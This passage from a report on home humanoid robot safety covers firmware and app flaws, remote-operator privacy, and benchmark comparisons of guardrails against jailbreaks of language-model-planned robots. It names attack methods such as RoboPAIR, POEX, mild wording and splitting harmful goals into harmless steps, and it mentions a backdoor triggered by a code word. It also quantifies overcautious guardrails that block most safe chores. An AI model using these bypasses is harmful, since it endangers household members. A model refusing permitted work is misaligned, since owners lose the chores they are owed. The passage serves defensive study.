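- **Servers.** Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports on a service that the company had left in an earlier robot without telling users. Makris could not say whether Unitree meant it for surveillance or had just been sloppy.
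- **Phone app.** The Go2 accepted programs from its Android app without checking whether someone had altered them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity.
- **Updates.** According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an outsider could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still trust them. The flaw appeared to affect every product the company sold in February 2026.

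Unitree had encrypted its updates, but an attacker could get the necessary keys. Encryption hides a file's contents. To check who made the file, a robot needs a digital signature, which the maker creates with a secret key that never leaves the company. Even a signature doesn't help if the maker ships something dangerous, perhaps unknowingly. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an experiment in which computer scientists planted a backdoor in a robot's AI model so that one code word would trigger dangerous behaviour.

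Accounts of what data Unitree robots transmit also conflict. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that he had found undisclosed data streams to servers in China, potentially including sound and images. Unitree says its robots work offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the local region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*. An outside audit of the network traffic could settle this for a given firmware version.

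Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. That is sensible advice for a laboratory, but harder to follow for a family whose robot depends on a phone app. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so unplugging the router may not disconnect it. A switch that physically cuts all three radios would let the household reliably shut out a remote intruder, provided the robot can reach a safe state by itself.

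Nobody appears to have published a comparable flaw in NEO or Figure 03. Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots partly because these are affordable and easy to get, so the lack of published flaws is only weak evidence that NEO and Figure 03 are secure.

### Expert Mode

Some people will control a home humanoid remotely with the owner's permission. In 1X's Expert Mode, an employee in a virtual-reality headset guides NEO through chores it doesn't know. Børnich, 1X's chief executive, acknowledged that operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Conversation's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026) notes that 1X has since announced software that the company says needs less human involvement.

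An operator can make the robot safer, because a person will usually realise that a toddler has wandered into the kitchen or that a request is sinister. But the video and the operator's commands both take time to arrive. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, NEO walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 28 cm before the operator's reaction reaches it. The robot therefore has to handle collisions itself, and it needs a safe state for when the connection drops while it is holding something.

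1X has described several controls on operators. All of them are company statements, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of any.

| Control | What 1X has said | What a test should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Owners decide when an operator can take over, and for which tasks | Whether the robot itself blocks a connection that the owner hasn't approved |
| Indicator lights | Rings at NEO's ears show its status | Whether they always show that an operator is connected, even after a break-in |
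| Blurring | Software can blur people in the operator's view | How often it misses someone, and whether it works before the video leaves the house |
| No-go zones | Owners can put parts of the home off limits | Whether an operator can steer the robot in anyway |
| Object limits | NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things | Whether software or an operator can override this |

The Jerusalem Post reports the consent rule. *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an entry in the third-party directory Robots in Life, adds that owners must approve every connection and that the system masks private conversations. *The NEO Robot*, a critical blog post, says the company also promises visual indicators.

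Requiring consent for each session could greatly reduce the damage from a stolen operator account. If 10,000 robots each have one hour of Expert Mode in a 168-hour week, about 60 sessions are open at any moment on average. When the robots themselves enforce consent, an intruder can reach only those 60 homes and has to wait for sessions to open in the others. But if 1X's servers enforce it, an intruder who controls the servers can reach all 10,000.

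The owner's consent also doesn't cover others in the house. A lodger or a cleaner may not know that someone in another city is watching, so a light they can recognise matters more to them than a setting in the owner's app. Ideally the light would share a circuit with the camera, so that no software could turn off one without the other.

Blurring can reduce safety. The operator can see a child's blurred outline well enough to avoid walking the robot into the child, but may not see a battery that the child is about to swallow.

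Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* attributes the object limits to Børnich. 1X has since listed pouring tea from a kettle among the abilities of NEO's new hands, so at least the limit on hot things seems to be a policy that can change. A household relying on that limit would need to know when it changes.

1X also advertises that owners, not just its employees, can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. This would be far more useful than a jailbreak to a former partner who still has the password. Any adult in the home should be able to remove that person's access as easily as changing a lock.

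### What the cameras give away

Images from a home robot's cameras can put people in physical danger as well as violate their privacy. From a few days of video, a burglar could learn when the house is empty, where the keys hang and whether there is a dog. A violent former partner could learn where someone now lives and when they are alone, and a thief could learn that an 85-year-old with a cabinet full of opioids goes to bed at nine.

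Even without the video, an intruder may be able to work out when the owners are away. Jang and colleagues suggest that owners schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home, so the chore list can show when they will be out. NEO's memory of appointments and past conversations may reveal more, and blurring faces does not protect any of this information.

According to The Conversation, 1X records operator sessions so that the robot can learn from them. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can opt out of some collection and sharing. Børnich acknowledged that there is always a risk of security breaches, The Jerusalem Post reports. Every connected product carries that risk, which is a good reason to store as little as possible and to delete recordings once the robot finishes a chore.

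But Børnich also describes privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner shares. People who are hiding from a violent ex-partner, or who live alone and can't get out of bed without help, have the most to lose from a leak, but they may also benefit most from a robot that works well. 1X could spare them from choosing between privacy and performance by training NEO on volunteers' data and giving everyone the same finished model.

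## Software checks on requests, plans and actions

A guardrail is a separate check that can block or change a request, plan or action. It is useful even when the planner is well trained to refuse, because someone who jailbreaks the planner still has to get past the guardrail. In one simulated home, guardrails cut the share of jailbreak attempts that ended in harm from almost half to between 6% and 36%. But the guardrail that prevented the most harm also blocked nine out of ten ordinary chores.

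### Checking the request, the plan or each action

*EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot watering a plant on a windowsill directly above a power strip. A guardrail could intervene at three points.

A guardrail could check the request before the planner starts work. This is fast, but a request like "water the plant" sounds harmless, so the guardrail would need a camera image or a list of objects to detect a hazard in the room.

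The guardrail could check the finished plan, which shows that the robot will pour water above the power strip without moving the strip first. The guardrail has to wait for the planner to finish, but the robot hasn't moved yet.

Finally, it could check each action just before the robot carries it out. By then it has the latest information, such as whether the strip is switched on. But the robot may already be at the window with a full watering can. If it were carrying hot oil instead, the stop itself could be dangerous.

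*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a classifier stopped attacks when it checked requests and when it checked plans. A classifier that checked the text of requests stopped attacks in 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded robot took for the same tasks. The same classifier took 30% to 88% of that time when it checked written plans.

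A guardrail that finds a problem can end the task or ask the planner for a new plan, such as one that moves the power strip before watering the plant. Replanning works much better if the guardrail describes the danger correctly. Choi and colleagues found that planners chose a remedy matching the human-written one 90.4% of the time when they received the right type of risk and the right hazard, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong.

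### Rules, classifiers and debates

The simplest guardrails use fixed rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the windowsill could be:

- **Trigger:** the robot is about to pour.
- **Check:** there is an electrical device below the target.
- **Enforce:** ask the user before continuing.

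A rule can also respond by stopping, running a different action or having a language model reconsider. Such rules are easy to inspect and take almost no time to run, but someone has to think of each hazard beforehand. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household robots, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were risky, but they missed 29% of the risky actions.

A trained classifier can recognise hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is a general classifier for conversations that include images. EMBGuard is a small model trained on 15,100 pairs of images and robot actions. It outputs whether an action is risky, the type of risk and which objects create the hazard.

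Classifiers still often misjudge whether an action in a real room is risky. On 329 photographs, the two versions of EMBGuard were right 51.6% and 54.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 58.4%, but it flagged 83.3% of the safe scenes as risky. On a smaller, balanced sample, people scored 85.6% and both versions of EMBGuard scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

Several models can also debate the decision. In the system that Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, describe, each model first judges the request separately. A critic then scores their arguments with a weighted sum:

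score = w₁ × logic + w₂ × risks identified + w₃ × evidence + w₄ × clarity

The evidence score penalises invented dangers, such as a broken wire that nobody mentioned. The models revise their answers using the scores and the critic's comments until they agree. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, the majority decides. A strong critic with weak debaters worked better than a weak critic with strong debaters, so a manufacturer should spend its computing budget on the critic.

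Some guardrails combine these approaches. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes short logical tests before each action, based on the current scene and similar past cases, and ordinary software runs the tests. For example, a test might stop the robot from starting a microwave with a fork inside. The system also checks recent actions against timing rules, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the system inserts the missing action.

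### RoboGuard, step by step

RoboGuard, introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), is designed to turn general safety rules into exact conditions for the place where the robot is working. It writes these conditions in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already applied temporal logic to robots controlled by language models, but earlier methods usually required a person to write out every constraint.

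RoboGuard works as follows:

1. An engineer gives it general rules and a list of the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. The robot supplies a map of the places, objects and people it has detected.
3. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes conditions. It never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it directly.
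4. Ordinary software combines the conditions and tests the plan against all of them.
5. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that meets the conditions.

Suppose a baby is asleep on the nursery floor, where a wheeled robot could run into it. From the rule against harming people, the model might write

G(!goto(nursery))

where G means "always" and ! means "not". The robot must therefore never go to the nursery. The planner proposes three steps:

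| Step | Action | Condition still met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(kitchen) | Yes |
| 2 | goto(hallway) | Yes |
| 3 | goto(nursery) | No |

The software rejects the plan before the robot moves. It tests only the three actions, so it would reject the plan whether the user gave an order, told a story or pretended to be a nurse.

This condition also prevents the robot from bringing the baby a blanket. A robot with hands could use a narrower one:

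G(pick_up(kettle) → (!goto(nursery) U put_down(kettle)))

The arrow means "implies" and U means "until", so whenever the robot picks up the kettle, it must stay out of the nursery until it has put the kettle down. The plan "pick up the kettle, go to the nursery" fails at the second step. The plan "pick up the kettle, put it down, go to the nursery" passes, even if the robot puts the kettle on the floor by the nursery door.

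Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the software always returns behaviour that satisfies the conditions, whatever plan it receives, but not that the conditions are right. If the baby isn't on the map, the model has no information that would lead it to write a condition about the nursery. In their tests, the failures came from missing or inadequate conditions. Some of the difficult cases involved timing, and others required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

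In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could also inspect the map and RoboGuard's conditions. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it. RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks, such as finding a chair or checking whether a door was closed.

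### Six guardrails under the same attacks

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of robot guardrails so far. They tested the guardrails on 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench, in a simulator with more than 80 home floor plans. The robot had 17 skills, and its planner was either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which newer models have since replaced.

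They tried five attacks on the unsafe tasks: giving a false context, exploiting the gap between words and actions, using mild wording, RoboPAIR and POEX. They tested six guardrails, including two classifiers placed at different points and run with and without camera images.

The table gives the text-only results, averaged over the five attacks. The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened, and the hazard success rate is the share that ended in the harmful result.

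| Guardrail and what it checks | Bypass rate, GPT-4o | Hazard success, GPT-4o | Hazard success, DeepSeek | Safe tasks blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | | 47.74% | 41.91% | |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, request | 40.00% | 20.10% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | 20.17% | 18.39% |
| EMBGuard, request | 33.07% | 19.72% | 17.47% | 18.06% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | 18.21% | 26.76% |
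| MADRA, request | 22.08% | 13.41% | 24.60% | 5.67% |
| RoboGuard, plan | 82.05% | 23.85% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
| AgentSpec, action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 31.56% | 3.68% |
| RoboSafe, action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 15.07% | 74.92% |

Every guardrail reduced harm. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe reduced harm the most but blocked 91.00% of safe tasks. The robot completed only 11.33% of safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checked only the request text, blocked 2.68% of safe tasks with either planner and still prevented more than half of the harm.

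The averages don't show how much results differ between attacks. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard's text-only request check reduced harm under RoboPAIR from 49.66% to 9.73%, but harm under mildly worded requests only from 32.43% to 24.75%. This is probably because the classifier reacts to suspicious language, which mild wording removes. An attacker can choose the most effective method, which was POEX against this check (a hazard success rate of 32.67%) and exploiting the gap between words and actions against RoboSafe (11.99%).

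Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek as the planner also raised the hazard success rate with MADRA from 13.41% to 24.60%. Some of the attacks adapt to the planner, so the attack texts were not the same in both tests. A manufacturer that replaces the planner therefore can't assume that an unchanged guardrail will work as well as before. Newer planners may refuse more of the attacks, but they may also be better at carrying out the ones they accept.

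Wang and colleagues also measured the processing time each guardrail needed per safe task. AgentSpec needed almost none, the two classifiers needed 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, RoboGuard 7.59, MADRA 9.72 and RoboSafe 22.81. By contrast, *RoboSafe* reports a time of 0.15 seconds with its guardrail and 0.13 without it. That measurement covers verifying and carrying out the action, but may leave out the time the language model needs to write the tests, which also adds to the user's wait.

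### Why camera images made the classifiers worse

Adding the robot's camera image weakened both classifiers at every position. With GPT-4o as the planner, the hazard success rate rose from 20.10% to 28.55% for Llama Guard's request check and from 19.72% to 32.37% for EMBGuard's. The image also weakened both classifiers when DeepSeek was the planner.

This is surprising because many hazards are visible only in the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects dominate the picture and dilute the warning signs in the text. The classifiers also blocked fewer safe tasks when they had images. With GPT-4o, for example, false alarms from Llama Guard's plan check fell from 21.67% to 11.71%. The images seem to have made the classifiers more lenient without making them much better at telling safe tasks from dangerous ones.

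*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can make better use of images if it learns which parts are relevant. HomeGuard first draws boxes around the objects the robot will handle and any nearby objects that could make the task dangerous. If someone asks the robot to pour a drink beside an open laptop, HomeGuard should mark both the glass and the laptop before judging the risk.

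The larger version of HomeGuard identified 90.98% of unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 13.14% of safe ones. Training the smaller version without a reward for drawing accurate boxes raised its false-alarm rate from 21.96% to 42.35%. Giving an ordinary vision-language model the correct boxes raised its detection rate from 66.67% to 84.71% without any extra training.

HomeGuard was not in the October comparison, and its main test used ordinary-sounding requests rather than jailbreaks. The test images were edited photographs of real rooms, with no moving people. On the simulated scenes in SafeAgentBench, its false alarm rate was 30.69%. Each check took about ten seconds, which is acceptable before a robot starts cooking but far too slow once a pan is tipping. These results don't show how HomeGuard would perform under attack, but they are a good reason to keep pursuing camera-based checks.

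### Why the developers' results look better

Several guardrails did much better in their developers' own tests than in the October comparison.

| Guardrail | Developers' result | October comparison, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | RoboPAIR succeeded 2.3% of the time | 82.05% bypass and 23.85% hazard success, averaged over five attacks |
| AgentSpec | No hazardous actions in household tasks | 35.55% hazard success |
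| MADRA | Rejected 92% of unsafe requests | 22.08% bypass |
| RoboSafe | 5.22% hazard success under a jailbreak, and 89% of safe tasks completed | 5.75% hazard success, and 11.33% of safe tasks completed |

The type of task probably explains much of the difference for RoboGuard. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot that moved around inspecting things. Most of the harm depended on where the robot went or what it looked at, and a condition such as G(!goto(nursery)) deals with that well. In the comparison, the robot handled household objects. A robot that puts a fork in the microwave may never leave the kitchen, so forbidding it to enter other rooms doesn't help.

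The choice of rules may matter too. RoboGuard's three original rules don't mention property, while half of the hazard categories in SafeAgentBench involve property damage. A guardrail that correctly enforces a rule against hurting people could still let the robot smash a vase. A manufacturer could add a rule about property, but it would have to test whether the language model turned that rule into the right conditions.

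RoboGuard's two scores in the comparison also need explaining, because it let 82.05% of attacks through but only 23.85% ended in harm. Part of the reason is that many attacks fail anyway. Without a guardrail, 47.74% succeeded, so if the attacks that got past RoboGuard had succeeded at the same rate, the result would have been

0.8205 × 0.4774 = 39.2%

The measured rate was much lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning, which can lead the robot to a safer plan even if RoboGuard doesn't detect the violation at first. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of a bypass, in which the guardrail never steps in. RoboGuard may also have caught the attacks that were most likely to work, so that the ones it missed were weaker and failed by themselves. The published averages don't show which explanation is right. RoboGuard looks slightly worse than AgentSpec on bypass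 rate alone, although far fewer attacks ended in harm with RoboGuard.

RoboSafe remained protective but was less useful than in its developers' experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute this to oversensitive tests written by its language model. The developers had used safe and unsafe tasks from the same benchmark, so the type of chore can't fully explain the difference. However, the developers used different planner designs, and they found that results depend on which language model runs the guardrail. A buyer would want to know how often the guardrail interrupts chores with the exact software in the robot.

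### Blocking harm and blocking chores

A household that makes 40 safe requests a day would face the following number of wrong refusals, using the rates with GPT-4o:

- Llama Guard on request text: 40 × 0.0268 = about 1 a day
- RoboSafe: 40 × 0.9100 = about 36 a day

An owner could tolerate one wrong refusal a day if it were easy to correct, but 36 a day would make the robot practically useless.

Looking only at refusals would make Llama Guard the obvious choice, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

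1 − (1 − p)⁵

A persistent attacker would have about a 67% chance of success against Llama Guard, which has an average hazard success rate of 20.10%. The chance would be about 26% against RoboSafe, the best protection in the comparison, which has a rate of 5.75%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be. The 20.10% is an average over many tasks, so some harmful tasks might work every time and others never. If every task were like that, five attempts at a randomly chosen task would still have only a 20.10% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts. Locking out harmful requests after two or three blocked attempts would make retrying less useful, but the robot would also need to avoid locking out someone whose safe requests keep causing false alarms.

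How many wrong refusals are worth accepting depends on how often someone tries to jailbreak the robot. Suppose a household makes 14,600 safe requests a year and faces one jailbreak attempt. Llama Guard would wrongly refuse about 390 requests and reduce the expected number of harmful results by 0.28, or roughly 1,400 wrong refusals for each harmful result prevented. RoboSafe would wrongly refuse about 13,300 requests and reduce the expected number of harmful results by 0.42, or roughly 32,000 wrong refusals for each one prevented. Both ratios would be much lower in a home where someone tried to misuse the robot every week. This calculation also counts a broken mug and a house fire equally, although a household would consider the fire much worse.

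It makes more sense for checks to be stricter when a task could do more damage. Strict checks on folding towels would waste the owner's time with false alarms and prevent little harm, but an extra check before the robot handles a knife, medicine or boiling water may be worthwhile. The robot should choose the check based on the objects involved, because an attacker can easily leave the word "knife" out of a request. For some of these tasks, the robot could ask an adult to confirm instead of refusing, so the adult could clear a false alarm with a tap on a phone, though this doesn't help when the adult is the attacker.

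Using several guardrails together might also help, but Wang and colleagues tested each one separately. With DeepSeek, Llama Guard on request text blocked 2.68% of safe tasks and MADRA blocked 5.67%. Together they would block between 5.67% and 8.35%, or about two or three in every 40 safe tasks, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The reduction in harm is harder to predict, because both might miss the same attacks.

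### Judging where the steps lead

An attacker can split a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless, so a guardrail has to check what the steps would do together. For example, someone could ask the robot to take a fan heater to the bedroom, close the curtains and switch the heater on, which could start a fire if the heater is against the curtains.

One way is to predict the state of the room after each action:

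sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

Here sₖ₋₁ is the state before action aₖ, and f predicts what the action will change. The guardrail allows the plan only if none of the predicted states is unsafe. It could treat "heater on, with fabric less than a metre away" as unsafe, regardless of how the user phrased the requests or which step came first.

The guardrail also needs a record of what happened before the current request. If someone moves the heater against a curtain on Monday and on Tuesday a different person asks the robot to switch it on, a check of Tuesday's plan alone could miss the danger. Comparing the plan with the room would help, provided the robot can detect that the curtain is touching the heater.

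RoboSafe's timing rules do part of this job, raising the average share of safe plans on long tasks with a timing hazard from 10.00% to 36.67%. Nearly two thirds of these tasks still didn't get a safe plan. The 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists several other ways to check plans. One of them, SafeGate, uses a logic solver to test plans against explicit safety contracts. Its developers have tried it in simulation and on a real robot.

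Predicting outcomes is harder when a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movement. EMBGuard needs a written description of the next action, and Choi and colleagues say it doesn't directly extend to VLAs. The survey also lists SafeDec, which restricts a model's outputs as the model generates them, but it was tested in simulation. Feng and colleagues recommend checking both what an action means and whether it meets physical constraints.

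The time each check takes limits what it can prevent. EMBGuard's smaller version takes 0.54 seconds per check on a powerful graphics card, while a pan that slips from a robot's hand 1.2 metres up hits the floor in 0.49 seconds. The guardrail therefore has to recognise the danger before the robot lifts the pan, and limits on force and speed have to work without waiting for the check to finish.

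## What standards and laws require

No standard or law in force in December 2026 appears to set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks for a home humanoid. Existing rules deal mainly with the robot's body, electrical parts and network connection. Some can also be read to cover manipulation by words, but the most relevant European rules take effect between January 2027 and August 2028.

Suppose a guest at a party persuades a home humanoid to pull a chair away as the host's mother sits down, by telling it that everyone is playing a game. She falls and breaks her hip. The robot moved slowly, used little force and kept its balance, so no physical limit stopped it, and moving chairs is one of its normal chores. The table shows whether each rule would have required the manufacturer to protect her.

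| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Protection against the guest required? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in use, revision awaiting approval when last listed in June | Only if designers treat the trick as foreseeable misuse |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft when last listed in June | No, because it excludes homes |
| ISO 13849 | In use | No, it grades protections that other rules require |
| UL 3300 | In use, voluntary | Not specifically |
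| China's nine humanoid standards | Proposed | Unknown until the ministry publishes drafts |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Arguably, as a foreseeable malicious attempt |
| EU AI Act | Requirements for machines due by 2 August 2028 | Probably, if the robot counts as high-risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Unclear |
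| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 | No, but the manufacturer may have to pay |
| US consumer product law | In force | No, but a regulator can seek a recall |

### Standards for robots that share space with people

A standard is a technical document that manufacturers can choose to follow unless a law or contract makes it binding. ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the closest match for a home humanoid. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile "servant" robots that fetch and carry. Its planned replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial robots, bases its requirements on physical contact with people, and includes more on the reliability of protective functions. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 but had not published it as of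 June 2026.

When ISO proposed a new standard for robots that have to keep balancing, it explained that the standards for driverless trucks and industrial arms don't deal with such machines. The resulting draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), covers robots that could become unstable without power, such as walking humanoids. But it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

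The standard that covers homes predates products like NEO, and the draft that covers balance excludes homes, so neither fully addresses home humanoids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft in April, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, including those used by people of any age or ability.

In 2025, the humanoid study group of the IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, identified gaps and recommended work in three areas. The first is classification, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a humanoid. The second is stability, because existing tests suit machines that stay upright without power. The third is interaction with people, who may expect a robot with a human shape to have human abilities and judgement. The host's mother at the party may have assumed that because the robot could move a chair,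 it would know not to move hers.

UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including those sold to consumers. It mainly covers fire, electric shock and mechanical injury. If NEO were certified, a family would know a good deal about the safety of its charger but very little about whether a guest could jailbreak the robot by talking to it.

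In May, IEEE RAS described the safety standards for domestic and industrial humanoids as "works in progress". Sárosi found that studies of humanoid safety have been slow to take up the main standards.

### Foreseeable misuse and deliberate attacks

Machine-safety standards have long required designers to consider foreseeable misuse, defined roughly as use that the designer didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a child might hang from the robot's arm, or an owner might overload it.

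Designers must first try to remove each hazard by changing the design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. If the guest's trick counts as foreseeable misuse, the manufacturer can't rely on a warning in the manual, such as "Do not let guests give instructions", when it could have built a guest permission level.

It isn't certain that the trick counts. Feng and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally use "safety" for random faults and accidental hazards, and "security" for deliberate attacks. A safety team might leave the trick to the security team because it was deliberate, while the security team might not consider it an attack because the guest never touched the network. Feng and colleagues add that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, brings the two fields together. But a technical report only offers guidance, so manufacturers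 don't have to follow it.

There is already a good argument for treating the guest's trick as foreseeable misuse, and each published jailbreak strengthens it. After researchers got a robot dog to obey all 35 of their harmful requests in 2024, a manufacturer could hardly claim that no one could have predicted a similar attempt at a party. A designer doesn't need to know whether the guest was malicious or joking, because the mother needs the same protection either way.

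### How reliable a protection has to be

ISO 13849 grades safety-rated functions, such as an emergency stop, into five performance levels by how often they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves them unable to protect anyone. At level d, the rate is between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. The last column shows what each level would mean for 10,000 robots that each run four hours a day, a total of 14.6 million hours a year.

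| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures a year in 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 146 to 1,460 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 44 to 146 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 to 44 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 to 15 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 to 1.5 |

Engineers choose the level by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Suppose a function prevents a heavy robot from collapsing onto people. The injury could be permanent and people are near the robot every day. The function then needs level d if people can usually step aside and level e if they can't. A family with a frail grandparent might therefore need a more reliable function than a family of healthy adults with the same robot. A standard for a particular type of machine can also set the level directly.

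Engineers usually reach level d by building the safety function so that a single fault can't disable it, for example with two separate circuits that check each other. They then calculate a failure rate from the known rates of the parts. They can't do this for a language model, because it has no parts with known failure rates and because a guest discovering a wording that jailbreaks it isn't a random fault.

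By a rough estimate, language-model guardrails fall far short of these levels. The most protective guardrail in the October 2026 comparison let 5.75% of jailbreak attempts end in harm when GPT-4o was the planner. If each robot faced one attempt a year, or one per 1,460 hours of use, that would mean one harmful result about every 25,000 hours, a rate 39 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is much too large for a manufacturer to treat such a guardrail as equivalent to an emergency stop.

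### China's nine proposed standards

China is planning rules specifically for humanoids. *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice from the industry ministry (MIIT), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards, which are legally binding in China. The consultation is only about whether to start these projects, so manufacturers don't have to meet any of the nine yet.

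Separate proposed Chinese standards would cover the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoid robots. According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), the ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and protect private spaces automatically. It would also prohibit designs that encourage emotional dependence, and give each robot a code that nobody can alter.

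These plans address some problems that Western standards barely mention, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention jailbreaks. The proposed code would identify the robot that pulled the chair away, but not the person who got it to do so. The plans also include rules on tracing responsibility, which could help the mother if they require a record of who gave each instruction.

A separate draft guideline calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports. It would introduce grades for what humanoids can do and common methods for testing them. A grade for resistance to manipulation would fit well into such a system, and buyers could use it to compare robots.

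### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It sets broad safety requirements, and manufacturers can show they meet them by following approved standards. Unlike most machine-safety rules, it explicitly requires control systems, where the risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

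This is probably the best argument the mother's lawyer could make that the law required a protection. The guest is a third party, the attempt was malicious or at least reckless, and published research makes it foreseeable. The manufacturer could reply that the provision was written for people who break into a control system, and that the guest merely spoke to a robot designed to take spoken requests. No court seems to have decided this question. If the guest was a six-year-old who was only playing, the lawyer would have to rely on the requirement to consider foreseeable misuse.

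The regulation also limits machines whose behaviour changes through learning. Their control systems must not let them act beyond a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. This strongly limits a machine that stacks boxes, but much less so a home humanoid, whose defined task may be "household chores" and whose movement space is the house, which would allow actions such as pulling out a chair.

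Outside assessment is mandatory for safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" behaviour produced by machine learning. This clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the home, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that the company freezes after training and replaces with a new version every month.

The rule could make it cheaper for companies to offer less protection, which a law shouldn't do. A company may need an outside assessment if it adds a learned person detector and declares it a safety function, but may not need one if it calls the same detector a convenience or leaves it out.

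The regulation might not apply to every home humanoid. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi can be exempt. A manufacturer could argue that its humanoid is a household appliance too, although a machine that can carry 25 kg upstairs has little in common with a robot vacuum. Early guidance from the European Commission would help, because the classification also affects how the AI Act applies.

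### The AI Act after its amendments

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that affect the safety of products. Providers must assess foreseeable misuse, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the system resilient against third parties who exploit its weaknesses. The Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which describes a jailbreak fairly well. But it is not clear that an abusive owner counts as a third party, so the resilience requirement protects the household better against guests than against the owner.

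The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally going to apply directly to machinery. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In its press release, *AI Act* (2026), Parliament promised "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety". The European Union adopted the final text on 8 July. Under that text, the high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

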